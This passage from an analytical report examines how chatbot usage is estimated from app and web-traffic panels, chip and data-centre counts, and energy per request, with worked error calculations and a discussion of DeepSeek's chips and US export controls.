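CAISI had a second measure that comes closer to actual use. DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter within four weeks of its release, about 25% more than the American open-weight model that CAISI used for comparison, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The article also changed "nearly" 1,000% to "more than" 1,000%. Together the two measures are good evidence that DeepSeek's use was growing fast, but they don't give a number of users, and CAISI didn't offer one. Overall,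 CAISI found that DeepSeek still lagged behind American models in adoption.

A later evaluation made a better comparison. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads a month after release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Comparing models on one platform at the same age removes much of the distortion. Size still distorts the comparison, because Kimi K2 Thinking is far too large for an ordinary computer and one version of gpt-oss can run on a good laptop. But size probably explains only part of the gap. Lambert and Brand compare models only with others of similar size, and the larger gpt-oss model still had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for its class.

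People who download a model to test it also add to its download count. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. A related figure is the number of derivatives, which are models that other people made by adapting the original. Luong (2026) noted in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Many derivatives may have no users, so Lambert and Brand count only those with more than five downloads. Even with that filter, they found a jump in June 2024 that was mostly spam.

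### Questions for the vendor

A buyer can reasonably expect answers to these questions. The European Commission, which has used Sensor Tower's data to set fees, could ask them as easily as a newspaper could.

1. Does the figure count people, accounts, devices or installations, and which stores and countries does it cover? For a Chinese service, ask about Android in China by name.
2. How many panel members in this country opened this app in this period? If the answer is 40, the margin from chance alone is about 31%.
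3. Who can't be in the panel, and how does the firm adjust for them? Ask about children, older people and work phones.
4. Does this app's maker share its data with the firm? Appfigures says that it never passes on a client's real figures as estimates, so a yes may not make the published number more exact.
5. Which apps of similar size and growth did the firm use for calibration? A model calibrated on games and shopping apps may do badly on a chatbot.
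6. How far off were earlier estimates for comparable apps when the true figure came out? Ask for the worst cases as well as the average.
7. How does the firm treat preinstalled apps, reinstalls and second phones?
8. When did the method last change, and did the firm recalculate earlier months? Appfigures has made more than 100 major updates to its models, and any of them could put a step in a chart that looks like growth.

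A buyer with its own app can also test a vendor's estimates against the app's real figures, as Appfigures' *How to Compare Your Downloads and Revenue with Estimates in Competitor Intelligence* suggests new clients do. A regulator can run the same test on a company that has already given it verified numbers, provided the vendor hasn't seen them.

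## Checking an estimate from web-traffic panels

Phone panels miss anyone who uses a chatbot only in a browser. Similarweb and Semrush fill that gap by estimating the traffic to almost any website, and analysts at the OECD and the World Bank have used these estimates to compare countries.

### How the firms build an estimate

Both firms start with people whose browsing they can observe, often because those people installed a free browser extension or app and accepted its terms. This produces clickstream data, a record of which pages each device opened and when. Semrush says its panel has more than 200 million people, who use over a hundred apps and extensions. It also says it works with hundreds of clickstream suppliers, so much of its data comes from other companies.

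Similarweb describes four sources of data. Its consumer products record what people do on the devices where they install them. Partners, including internet providers, supply data from their networks. Software collects public information from millions of web pages. Some website owners share their analytics, the counts that tools such as Google Analytics make on the site itself.

The firms use these shared analytics for calibration. In simplified form:

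estimated visitors = share of the panel that visited × online population × correction factor

The correction factor comes from the sites that share their counts. Similarweb had more than 100,000 sites and apps in this "learning set" when Bohm described it on the company's website. She warned customers that desktop visits in the UK and Japan might appear to rise as more sites there joined the set. A chart of chatbot use in Japan could therefore show growth even if use had not changed.

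Neither firm publishes enough for an outsider to rebuild an estimate. Similarweb's account of its method leaves out the panel size, weights and margins of error, and doesn't name the products or partners that supply the data. A buyer can't tell from it how many panel members live in Portugal, or how many of those use a work computer.

The meaning of "visitor" also needs checking. According to Similarweb's help page *Unique Visitors*, the firm counts each device once, then adds desktop and mobile visitors without removing duplicates. A newer measure, which the firm announced in *Understand Absolute Reach with Deduplicated Traffic Data*, estimates the number of people across devices. This is closer to what most readers want, but it also requires the firm to work out which devices belong to the same person.

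A change of web address can distort a series too. ChatGPT moved to a new address in May 2024. Similarweb doesn't transfer a site's history to its new address, so someone who looks up only the new one will see a service that seems to start from nothing in 2024. Similarweb may also count a single visit at both addresses if the old page forwards people from within the browser, so adding the two totals may count some visits twice.

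### Tests against websites' own counts

The most detailed academic test is by Jansen, Jung and Salminen (2022), in *Measuring user interactions with websites*. They compared Similarweb with Google Analytics on visits, unique visitors, bounce rate (the share of visits that end after one page) and average visit length. The comparison covered 86 websites in 26 countries, using monthly averages from September 2019 to August 2020. Half of the sites belonged to American organisations, and 36 were news and media sites.

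Some of the errors that they published don't match their own totals, so the table gives both.

| Measure | Google Analytics | Similarweb | Published error | Error worked out from the two figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits, all sites | 1,703.5 million | 1,060.1 million | 19.4% too low | 38% too low |
| Monthly unique visitors, all sites | 834.7 million | 439.0 million | 38.7% too low | 47% too low |
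| Average bounce rate | 56.2% | 63.0% | 25.2% too high | 12% too high |
| Average visit length | 203 seconds | 464 seconds | 56.2% too high | 128% too high |

The published error for visit length comes from dividing the gap by Similarweb's figure instead of Google's. The smaller published errors for visits and visitors may be averages of each site's error, with small and large sites weighted equally. If so, Similarweb undercounted the largest sites by more than the smaller ones, which would matter for a site as large as ChatGPT's.

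Jansen and colleagues called the differences "systematic", which is right about their direction, since Similarweb's visitor figure was too low for 82 of the 86 sites. The two services also ranked the sites in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.95 for both visits and visitors. But ranking these sites is much easier than ranking two chatbots of similar size, because the sites ranged from about 2,000 to 292 million visits a month and even rough estimates would put them in nearly the right order.

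The test may also have been easy for Similarweb, because every site in it had connected its Google Analytics account to Similarweb, which uses such accounts to correct its model. The researchers dropped five of their original 91 sites because the two services differed by orders of magnitude and they found no pattern that explained why. A policymaker who looks up a single website can't know whether its estimate has the same problem.

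Google's count is also inexact because it relies on cookies. Jansen and colleagues guess that it overstates monthly visitors by about 20%. Even after adjusting for that, Similarweb's total would be about 37% too low.

SparkToro's *Which 3rd-Party Traffic Estimate Best Matches Google Analytics?* (2022) reported a larger test. SparkToro, which sells audience research to marketers, asked website owners to share their analytics and kept 641 sites after removing incomplete records and a few dozen outliers. It compared a year of their data, from 2020 and 2021, with estimates from Semrush, Similarweb, Datos and Ahrefs, though Ahrefs covers only visits from search engines. Similarweb did best on larger sites, coming within 30% of Google's figure about 63% of the time. Semrush had the highest overall correlation with Google's figures, 0.79 compared with 0.66 for Similarweb.

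SparkToro compared the providers' visits with Google's users because those two measures matched best. This makes the providers look more accurate than they are. There are fewer users than visits, so a provider can miss many visits and still come close to the number of users. In the data from Jansen and colleagues, Similarweb's visits are 38% below Google's visits but only 27% above Google's users.

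The worst errors in SparkToro's test were on the largest sites, with more than 250,000 users a month. SparkToro concluded that no provider's numbers were accurate enough to include in its own product. It also used a machine-learning model to combine the providers' estimates, but the results were hardly better than the best single provider's.

On its help page about accuracy, Similarweb says this study found its estimates the most accurate. This fairly summarizes one of SparkToro's comparisons but omits the overall verdict. Similarweb also says there that it is strongest on sites with 5,000 to 100,000 monthly users, a range that excludes every major chatbot. On another help page, it says that estimates improve as sites get bigger. Both claims can be true of the typical site, because a larger sample reduces chance errors, but SparkToro's worst cases show that estimates for large sites can still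 be far off.

OWOX's *Comparing Accuracy* covers January 2020 traffic to 787 sites with more than 100,000 monthly visitors each. OWOX sells analytics software and used its own customers' data, and the study doesn't define its error measure precisely. The study found that Similarweb deviated from Google Analytics by 57% to 61% for sites of every size, while Semrush deviated by 45% for sites with more than a million visits a month. On smaller sites, Semrush was often closer than Similarweb, but when it was wrong, its errors were larger.

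The studies disagree on whether Similarweb's estimates tend to be too low or too high. OWOX, like Jansen and colleagues, found that they tend to be too low. But a Czech comparison of 487 sites, which Jansen and colleagues summarise, found that they tended to be too high, and that they came within 30% of a local measurement service's figures for 49% of sites. A correction worked out in one country can therefore make an estimate for another country worse.

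### Correcting an estimate and giving a range

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a chatbot's website has more than 45 million monthly visitors in the EU, and Similarweb's estimate is 30 million. Jansen and colleagues suggest adding 20% as a rule of thumb, which gives 36 million. Their more specific advice for unique visitors is to add about 40%, which gives 42 million. But adding 40% doesn't undo a 40% undercount. If a panel finds 60 of every 100 visitors, its figure has to rise by two thirds to get back to 100. The right operation is division:

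corrected figure = estimate ÷ share of visitors that the panel finds

That share is 53% in the study's totals, which gives 57 million. But a few very large sites dominate the totals. The researchers also report averages on a logarithmic scale, which treats estimates of half and double the true figure as equally large errors. On that scale, the panel counts 56% of a typical site's visitors, so the corrected figure is about 53 million.

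The regulator also needs to know how far a single site can stray from the typical one. Jansen and colleagues don't report that spread for visitors, but their test statistic makes it possible to work it out. The average gap between the two services was 0.25 in base-10 logarithms, across 86 sites, with a t-value of 12.60:

standard deviation = 0.25 × √86 ÷ 12.60 ≈ 0.184

If the errors follow a bell curve on this scale, about 95% of sites lie within a factor of 10^(1.96 × 0.184), or roughly 2.3, of the typical correction. Dividing and multiplying 53 million by 2.3 gives a range for the chatbot of about 23 million to 122 million. The chance that the figure is above 45 million is about two in three.

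Those 53 million visitors are what Google Analytics would have counted, which includes some people more than once. If it overstates visitors by 20%, the best estimate is about 44 million people, just below the threshold. The regulator can't tell from this evidence which side of the threshold the service is on. Ignoring the double counting, the whole range would fall on one side of 45 million only if Similarweb's figure were above about 58 million or below about 11 million.

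This range is still too narrow, because it ignores the five sites the researchers dropped and the possibility that chatbots behave differently from news sites. The best way to narrow it is to collect true counts for similar services. If the errors for other chatbots had half the spread, the range would shrink to about 35 million to 81 million.

Jansen and colleagues also suggest finding the gap for one known website and applying it to related ones. The correction then includes the known site's own error. If that error is unrelated to the other site's error, the 95% range widens from a factor of 2.3 to about 3.2, so the average gap across many sites is a better guide. A single site helps only when its audience closely resembles that of the site being estimated.

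### Why chatbots need new tests

All three main studies used data from before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. Google has since replaced the version of Google Analytics that was standard at the time, and Similarweb adjusted its model to match, according to its *New Data Version*. The same update filtered out more automated traffic and added 30 million web domains, mostly small ones. The old error rates may therefore overstate or understate the errors in Similarweb's current estimates.

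Newer tests are scarce. TheYachtMarket's *Measured website statistics vs estimated* compared Similarweb with Google Analytics for one boat-sales website's UK traffic from April to June 2024, and found that Similarweb's estimate of visits was off by 30%. One site is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the earlier studies.

There appears to be no public test of web panels against an AI company's own records, and chatbots differ from the sites in the older studies in ways that could matter. Many people use chatbots at work, where an employer may block the browser extensions that feed a panel. Many also keep a chat open for hours. Similarweb starts a new visit after 30 minutes without activity, so someone who asks one question an hour through an eight-hour day makes eight visits. Visits could therefore rise because the same people keep a chat open and return to it during the day.

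Comparisons with OpenAI's own figures offer a partial check. DataReportal noted in October 2025 that Similarweb's figures for ChatGPT were somewhat lower than OpenAI's. The gap remained in 2026. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* gives 655 million monthly unique visitors for generative AI websites worldwide in the year to May 2026, while OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone in February. Similarweb's total should be larger, because it covers many services and a longer counting period.

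The figures differ partly because the 655 million covers only websites, while OpenAI also counts people who use only the app. OpenAI's count may also include duplicates. Since nobody outside the company knows how large either effect is, dividing 655 by 900 doesn't produce a usable correction factor.

### The OECD's measure of chatbot use

The OECD's June 2026 analysis uses the kind of figure that suits a country comparison best, unique visitors with duplicates across devices and sites removed. Its analysts took Similarweb's estimate of how many people in each country visited the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini websites in a month and divided it by the population:

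usage rate = people who visited at least one of the three sites ÷ total population

The series covers members of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works with the OECD, from February 2024 to March 2026. In the year to January 2026, the average rate rose from 18% to 28%, and the rates in Japan and Türkiye more than doubled. Singapore had the highest rate, which rose from 36% to 63%.

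The analysts left out other chatbots, arguing that their users almost always use one of the big three too. This is plausible for most members but worth checking country by country, because the measure misses anyone who uses only DeepSeek. Semrush estimates that DeepSeek's website had more than twice as many visits as Gemini's worldwide in April 2025.

The authors note that their measure, like other user counts, leaves out built-in AI and API use. They also say that estimates for small countries may be unreliable, and they left out eleven countries, including Estonia, Iceland and Luxembourg, for lack of data. They add that all the estimates depend on Similarweb's panel and its biases. The article gives the authors' own views, not the OECD's official position, so a ministry shouldn't cite the 28% as an official statistic.

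The growth estimate is more reliable than the estimated level. If Similarweb counts the same share of users in both years, its errors cancel out when one year's figure is divided by the other's, and use grew by a little over half, whatever that share is. The calculation fails if Similarweb's panel or model changed during the year. It also understates growth if people moved from the website to the app.

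The correction from the earlier example can't simply be applied to the level. Dividing Singapore's 63% by 0.56 gives 112% of the population. Allowing for cookies that Google counts twice lowers this to about 93%, which is still implausibly high for a population that includes babies. Either the error is much smaller for the deduplicated measure or it is much smaller in Singapore, and nobody outside Similarweb can tell which. One outside check is a survey figure from the OECD's own database. ITIF (2026) gives it as 36.8% of people using generative AI in 2025, but it covers a whole year and somewhat different countries.

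### The World Bank's country rankings

In *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, World Bank researchers Liu and Wang (2024) used Semrush's data to compare far more countries. They tracked the 40 most visited generative AI websites and found ChatGPT traffic in 209 of 218 economies. The United States led in March 2024 with 483 million visits, followed by India, Brazil, the Philippines and Indonesia. In visits per internet user, Singapore and Brunei came first with 2.67, the United States fell to ninth, and India was not in the top thirty.

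Their follow-up, Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, covered 60 websites and separated how many people use ChatGPT from how often they use it:

visits per internet user = share of internet users who use ChatGPT × visits per ChatGPT user

In high-income countries in April 2025 this was 24.3% × 8.02, or 1.95 visits a month. In low-income countries it was 0.68% × 12.39, or 0.08. The gap between rich and poor countries therefore comes from the share of people who use ChatGPT, since the few users in poor countries visit more often than users elsewhere. An error in the number of visitors would raise one term and lower the other, so the split between the two terms is less certain than the total.

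Liu and Wang checked Semrush's ChatGPT estimates against Google Trends, which measures how often people search for a term, and found that the two rose and fell together. This supports the trend in Semrush's estimates but not their level. SparkToro, however, was surprised by how poorly Google searches for a brand predicted traffic to its website. But SparkToro compared hundreds of sites with one another, while Liu and Wang followed one site over time, which is easier to do with search data.

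Liu and Wang reported that middle-income countries supplied more than half of generative AI traffic in March 2024. Using data from Semrush's later algorithm, Liu and colleagues put the high-income share at about 55% for April 2024. High-income countries are unlikely to have overtaken the rest in a month, so the difference probably comes mostly from the change in the data. The estimates of ChatGPT users also differ. The 2024 paper gave a plateau of about 500 million a month from mid-2023, while the 2025 paper gives 391 million for April 2024. Because the data had changed, Liu and colleagues extracted all their data in June 2025 and reused none of the figures from the earlier paper.

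Semrush covers China poorly, as do phone panels that rely on the two big app stores. It works best with traffic that comes through Google and captures little from Baidu, China's main search engine. Semrush estimated 1.5 million visits to Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2024. Baidu said in April that the chatbot had more than 200 million users. Baidu's figure may include people who signed up and never came back, but the gap is so large that Semrush's estimate for China is of little use.

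Small countries pose a different problem because they often top the rankings but have the least data. Liu and colleagues estimated that 80% of internet users in Singapore used ChatGPT in April 2025. The OECD's measure for Singapore, which covers three chatbots and the whole population, was 36% in January 2025 and 63% a year later. Almost everyone in Singapore is online, so the different denominators explain little of the gap. Semrush may count one person's phone and laptop as two users, and people elsewhere may appear to be in Singapore if they use a virtual private network (VPN) that routes their traffic through it. Liu and colleagues warn that VPNs distort the figures for small economies most.

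Luxembourg and Lithuania came next in their ranking, at around 50%, and the OECD had too little data to include either. Lithuania wasn't among the top thirty countries for visits per internet user in March 2024 but was in the top three by April 2025. Real growth, VPN traffic and Semrush's revisions could each have contributed to this rise. A ministry can more safely say that Singapore has one of the highest rates of chatbot use in the world than that it ranks first or that Lithuania ranks third.

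Checking such a ranking independently is difficult. The World Bank has published the code for the 2025 paper but can't release the Semrush data, which are confidential under its licence. A ministry that doubts its country's figure can read every step of the calculation, but to repeat it, the ministry has to buy the data, which Semrush may have changed by then.

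## Checking an estimate built from chips, power and computing

Phone and web panels miss requests sent through an API, but those requests still have to run on chips, and chips cost money, draw power and give off heat. Analysts can therefore start from the machines and work towards usage. The basic calculation is:

daily requests = chips × share used for inference × utilisation × tokens per chip per day ÷ tokens per request

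Here, tokens per chip per day is the theoretical maximum, and utilisation is the fraction of that maximum a chip actually produces. The result is a number of requests, so to get a number of people the analyst has to divide again by requests per person, another figure that outsiders have to assume.

### Counting the chips

One way to count chips is to start from the chipmakers' accounts. According to the *Methodology* for chip sales by Epoch AI, a research group, 80% to 85% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from computing products and the rest from networking. Epoch AI subtracts the networking revenue and a little more for software and cloud services, then estimates how many chips the remaining revenue represents. Its *AI Chip Sales* reports that it is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has also disclosed some shipments directly, and least confident in those for Amazon's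 Trainium chips.

To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100e.

A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be running yet. Companies had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

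Another method is to look at the buildings. Large AI data centres need cooling equipment that is visible from above, so analysts can count the units in satellite images and estimate how much heat they remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres gives these formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the most power the computing equipment can draw. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole building's power divided by its IT power. In one test, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

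Mistakes can be much larger if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for one building of that size. Permits, company statements and chip counts help catch such errors. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

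The resulting database covered an estimated 46% of the world's running AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The world total could therefore be 1.3 to 3.3 times what the database contains. Coverage was about 15% when the database launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Comparing the launch total with today's would therefore count newly found sites as newly built ones. The gaps are uneven. Most of the sites are in the United States, many data centres under 100 MW are missing, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans to count.

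Outsiders can check this work because Epoch AI publishes its method, though it does not explain how it reads each image. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also uses satellite images, sells its data-centre model to companies instead of publishing it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes.

Spending is a third route to a chip count, and the only practical one for a company that rents its chips and discloses nothing else:

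chips = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) applies this to Anthropic at the end of 2024. Press reports of its cloud bills suggest it was spending about $3.6 billion a year by then. At an assumed $1.95 per H100e-hour, that pays for about 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

Analysts can compare two methods of estimating OpenAI's computing capacity. The company disclosed that it used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100e (1.25 to 2.19 million). Reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The two estimates agree well, although the same methods were about 30% apart for the end of 2024.

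The evidence on Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is weaker. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100e rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a direct competitor, wrote for its investors. In it, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three quarters of its own, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing. If Anthropic's compute were also 42% of OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100e, below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Anthropic may have paid less for its chips or added most of them late in the year, and Epoch AI can't tell which. Epoch AI says in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that its models involve "some guesswork".

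### The share that answers requests, and how fast it works

AI companies also use their chips to train models and run experiments. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, with more going to research the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

A figure for one site can be badly misleading about the whole company. In July 2024, a press report quoted by Willison (2024) said that ChatGPT was running on about 290,000 of the 350,000 A100-equivalent chips in a cluster that OpenAI rented from Microsoft. That 83% share applies only to that cluster. A worldwide chip count is an even worse guide to chatbot use, because the five leading American developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest does other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people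 see on Instagram.

The number of tokens a chip can produce is harder to estimate than the number of chips. By its specifications, one Nvidia GB200 chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. In tests for SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2*, a GB200 system performed up to 55 times as well as H100s when each user had to receive 75 tokens a second. That is an extreme case, but it shows that an analyst can have the right number of H100 equivalents and still be far off on tokens.

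The length of a request matters about as much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had run one large open model, Kimi K2.6. The estimate ranged from 500 million output tokens a second, if each request contains 128,000 tokens of input, as a coding agent's might, to 20 billion, if each contains 8,000. Epoch AI had already adjusted its model to match 111 real test runs, so most of this 40-fold range comes from differences in the requests.

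### How the errors combine

Suppose each of the five factors in the first formula could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If all five errors happened to push the result the same way, it would be wrong by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. Independent errors partly cancel out. Multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms, and independent errors add as the square root of the sum of their squares. Measured in doublings, each error is 1, so:

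combined error = √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24 doublings

combined factor = 2^√5 ≈ 4.7

An estimate of 1 billion requests a day therefore means somewhere between about 210 million and 4.7 billion. Finding the exact value of one input only reduces the combined uncertainty from a factor of 4.7 to 4. A very poorly known input has a much larger effect. If tokens per chip were uncertain by a factor of ten and the other four inputs by a factor of two each, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 15.

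OpenAI provides a rare chance to check the whole calculation against a real count. The values below for speed, utilisation and length come from Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025).

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Chips, end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e |
| Share used for inference | 50% |
| Utilisation | 10% |
| Tokens per chip per day, in theory | 432 million |
| Tokens per request | 500 |
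| Result | 75 billion requests a day |

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use counted about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or 2.6 billion a day. The company had roughly half as much computing in July as in December, so a fairer estimate for July is 35 billion a day. Dividing that by 4.7 gives a lower limit of 7.5 billion, still almost three times the real count.

The calculation was off because it counted all of OpenAI's inference as short chatbot answers. The same chips also serve API customers, run coding agents, and make images and videos, and some sit idle when demand is low. A range based on the uncertainty in each factor doesn't correct for a wrong assumption about the typical request.

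### Electricity per chatbot request

Some analysts estimate usage without counting chips, by dividing a service's electricity use by the energy each request needs. The most common figure for that energy is about 3 watt-hours (Wh), or ten times that of a Google search. It comes from *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a commentary in *Joule* that derives it in two ways.

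The first began with an estimate by SemiAnalysis. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, assumed that ChatGPT had 13 million daily users who each received 15 responses of 2,000 tokens. That makes 195 million responses a day, and they calculated that OpenAI would need 3,617 servers, idle half the time, to produce them. Running at full power, those servers would use 564 MWh a day:

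564 MWh ÷ 195 million requests ≈ 2.9 Wh per request

De Vries presented this as an upper limit. It also depends on an assumed number of users, so dividing ChatGPT's electricity use by 2.9 Wh to estimate how much people use the service partly reproduces that assumption.

De Vries's second method started from a remark by the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that an exchange with a language model probably costs ten times as much as a keyword search. De Vries multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten to get 3 Wh. But the chairman was talking about cost, which includes the price of the chips. The agreement between the two results is therefore weak support for either.

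The figure soon appeared in official forecasts. In *Electricity 2024*, the International Energy Agency used 2.9 Wh, without the "at most", to calculate that ChatGPT-style answers to all 9 billion daily Google searches would need almost 10 TWh more electricity a year. The Electric Power Research Institute, which US utilities fund, used the same figure in its 2024 report on data centres. News outlets, including Live Science in *Why do AI chatbots use so much energy?*, repeated the comparison with Google.

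In February 2025 Epoch AI redid the calculation for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and got about 0.3 Wh. It assumed the model used 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) for each token, with two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer takes 100 trillion operations. An H100 could do that in a tenth of a second at full speed, or in one second at 10% utilisation. Each chip, with its share of the server and building, draws about 1,050 watts, which comes to 0.29 Wh over one second.

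Most of the difference from the older estimate came from assuming 500 tokens per answer instead of 2,000. Epoch AI also assumed a newer chip, a somewhat smaller model and servers running below full power. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh, but he gave no method and didn't define a query. Mytton complained in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* that much was missing. In August Google published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, which gave 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps and explained what the figure covered. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the rest of the server 0.06 Wh, and idle backup machines and building overheads such as cooling 0.02 Wh each. Google got 0.10 Wh for the same kind of prompt when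 it used a narrower measure like those in some earlier studies.

| Published | Energy | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | At most 2.9 Wh | De Vries | Average ChatGPT request, from assumed users and servers at full power |
| February 2025 | About 0.3 Wh | Epoch AI | Typical GPT-4o answer of 500 tokens, including server and building |
| June 2025 | 0.34 Wh | OpenAI | "Average query", not defined |
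| August 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Google | Median Gemini text prompt, including idle machines and building |

Google's figure is a median and OpenAI's is an average, and only an average can be multiplied by the number of prompts to get a total. If 90 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and 10 use 5 Wh each, the median is 0.24 Wh but the average is 0.72 Wh. Multiplying the median by 100 would miss about two thirds of the electricity.

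Neither company's figure is audited, but other estimates for short answers are now close to both. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, found a median of 0.31 Wh and concluded that some prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and found that five independent ones for the standard chat systems agreed within a factor of 1.8. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a higher figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt, partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

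### Long reasoning and agents

The old figure was too high for a short answer, but the new ones are far too low for much of what people do with AI in 2026. Bahi's central values are 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, 4.7 Wh for an answer that involves long reasoning, and 150 Wh for a task given to a coding agent. The reasoning figure ranges from 1.1 to 34 Wh, and nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single study.

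In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated his own energy use from eight weeks of Claude Code logs. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model and used 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated about 150 Wh per prompt (range 60 to 290 Wh), roughly 600 times the energy of an ordinary chat prompt. Hausfather is one of only two analysts behind Bahi's agent estimates, so his figure doesn't confirm Bahi's 150 Wh. He also describes himself as an unusually heavy user.

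About 96% of Hausfather's tokens were cache reads, meaning earlier parts of the session that the model rereads at every step. Rereading a stored token takes much less energy than processing a new one, but nobody outside the companies knows how much less. Hausfather assumed it takes 10% as much, and also tried 1% and 25%. *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, a November 2026 study of coding agents, also found that rereading made up about 95% of tokens. Its method, which separates stored tokens from new ones, gave an energy estimate about 25 times that of an existing tool, EcoLogits, for the same work.

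Measuring only the AI chips can also miss much of a system's power use. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports tests of a small open model on 50 programming tasks, in which the AI chips used only 56% of the system's power and much of the rest went to ordinary processors. In Google's chat figures, the AI chips account for 70% of the server's power, so a correction for the missing power based on chatbots would be too small for agents.

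These differences make electricity a very poor guide to the number of requests. A data centre using a constant 1 GW, all for inference, would use 24 GWh a day. That is enough for 8 billion requests at 3 Wh, 80 billion at 0.3 Wh or 160 million agent tasks at 150 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that total energy use could more than double if only a tenth of requests involved long reasoning.

### DeepSeek's chips and the US Congress

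After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American politicians wanted to know how a Chinese company had trained it despite US export controls on advanced chips. DeepSeek had reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, which the United States had barred from export to China since 2022.

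SemiAnalysis then published an estimate of about 50,000 chips, but stressed that these were not all H100s. It believed that DeepSeek had around 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and a larger number of H20s. Nvidia had designed the H800 and H20 to comply with the export rules. DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 is compatible with this estimate, because it counts only the chips used in a single training run, while the 50,000 includes every chip the company could use.

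In April 2025 a US House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which found that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. That wording includes chips Nvidia sold legally before they were restricted. The United States didn't restrict the H800 until October 2023, and it began requiring a licence for the H20 only days before the report came out. If most of DeepSeek's chips were H800s and H20s, the committee's statement could be true without any smuggling.

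Whether DeepSeek had evaded export controls therefore depended on the 10,000 or so H100s, and on when and where it got them, rather than on its total number of chips. The committee also asked Nvidia for details of its sales in Asia, which could provide better evidence than any outside count. Nvidia said in June 2025 that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. A senior US official told Reuters the same month that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, but neither Nvidia nor the official published the evidence.

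The estimate of 50,000 chips is even less useful for working out how many people used DeepSeek. In March 2025 the company published data for one day of its website, app and API, when an average of about 1,800 H800s handled all the requests and produced 168 billion output tokens. An analyst who multiplied that output per chip by 50,000 would have overstated DeepSeek's use by a factor of about 28. DeepSeek also said that it moved chips from inference to research at night, so the share used for inference changed over the day.

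Counting Nvidia chips has since become a worse guide to Chinese AI in general. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

### Limits, growth and location

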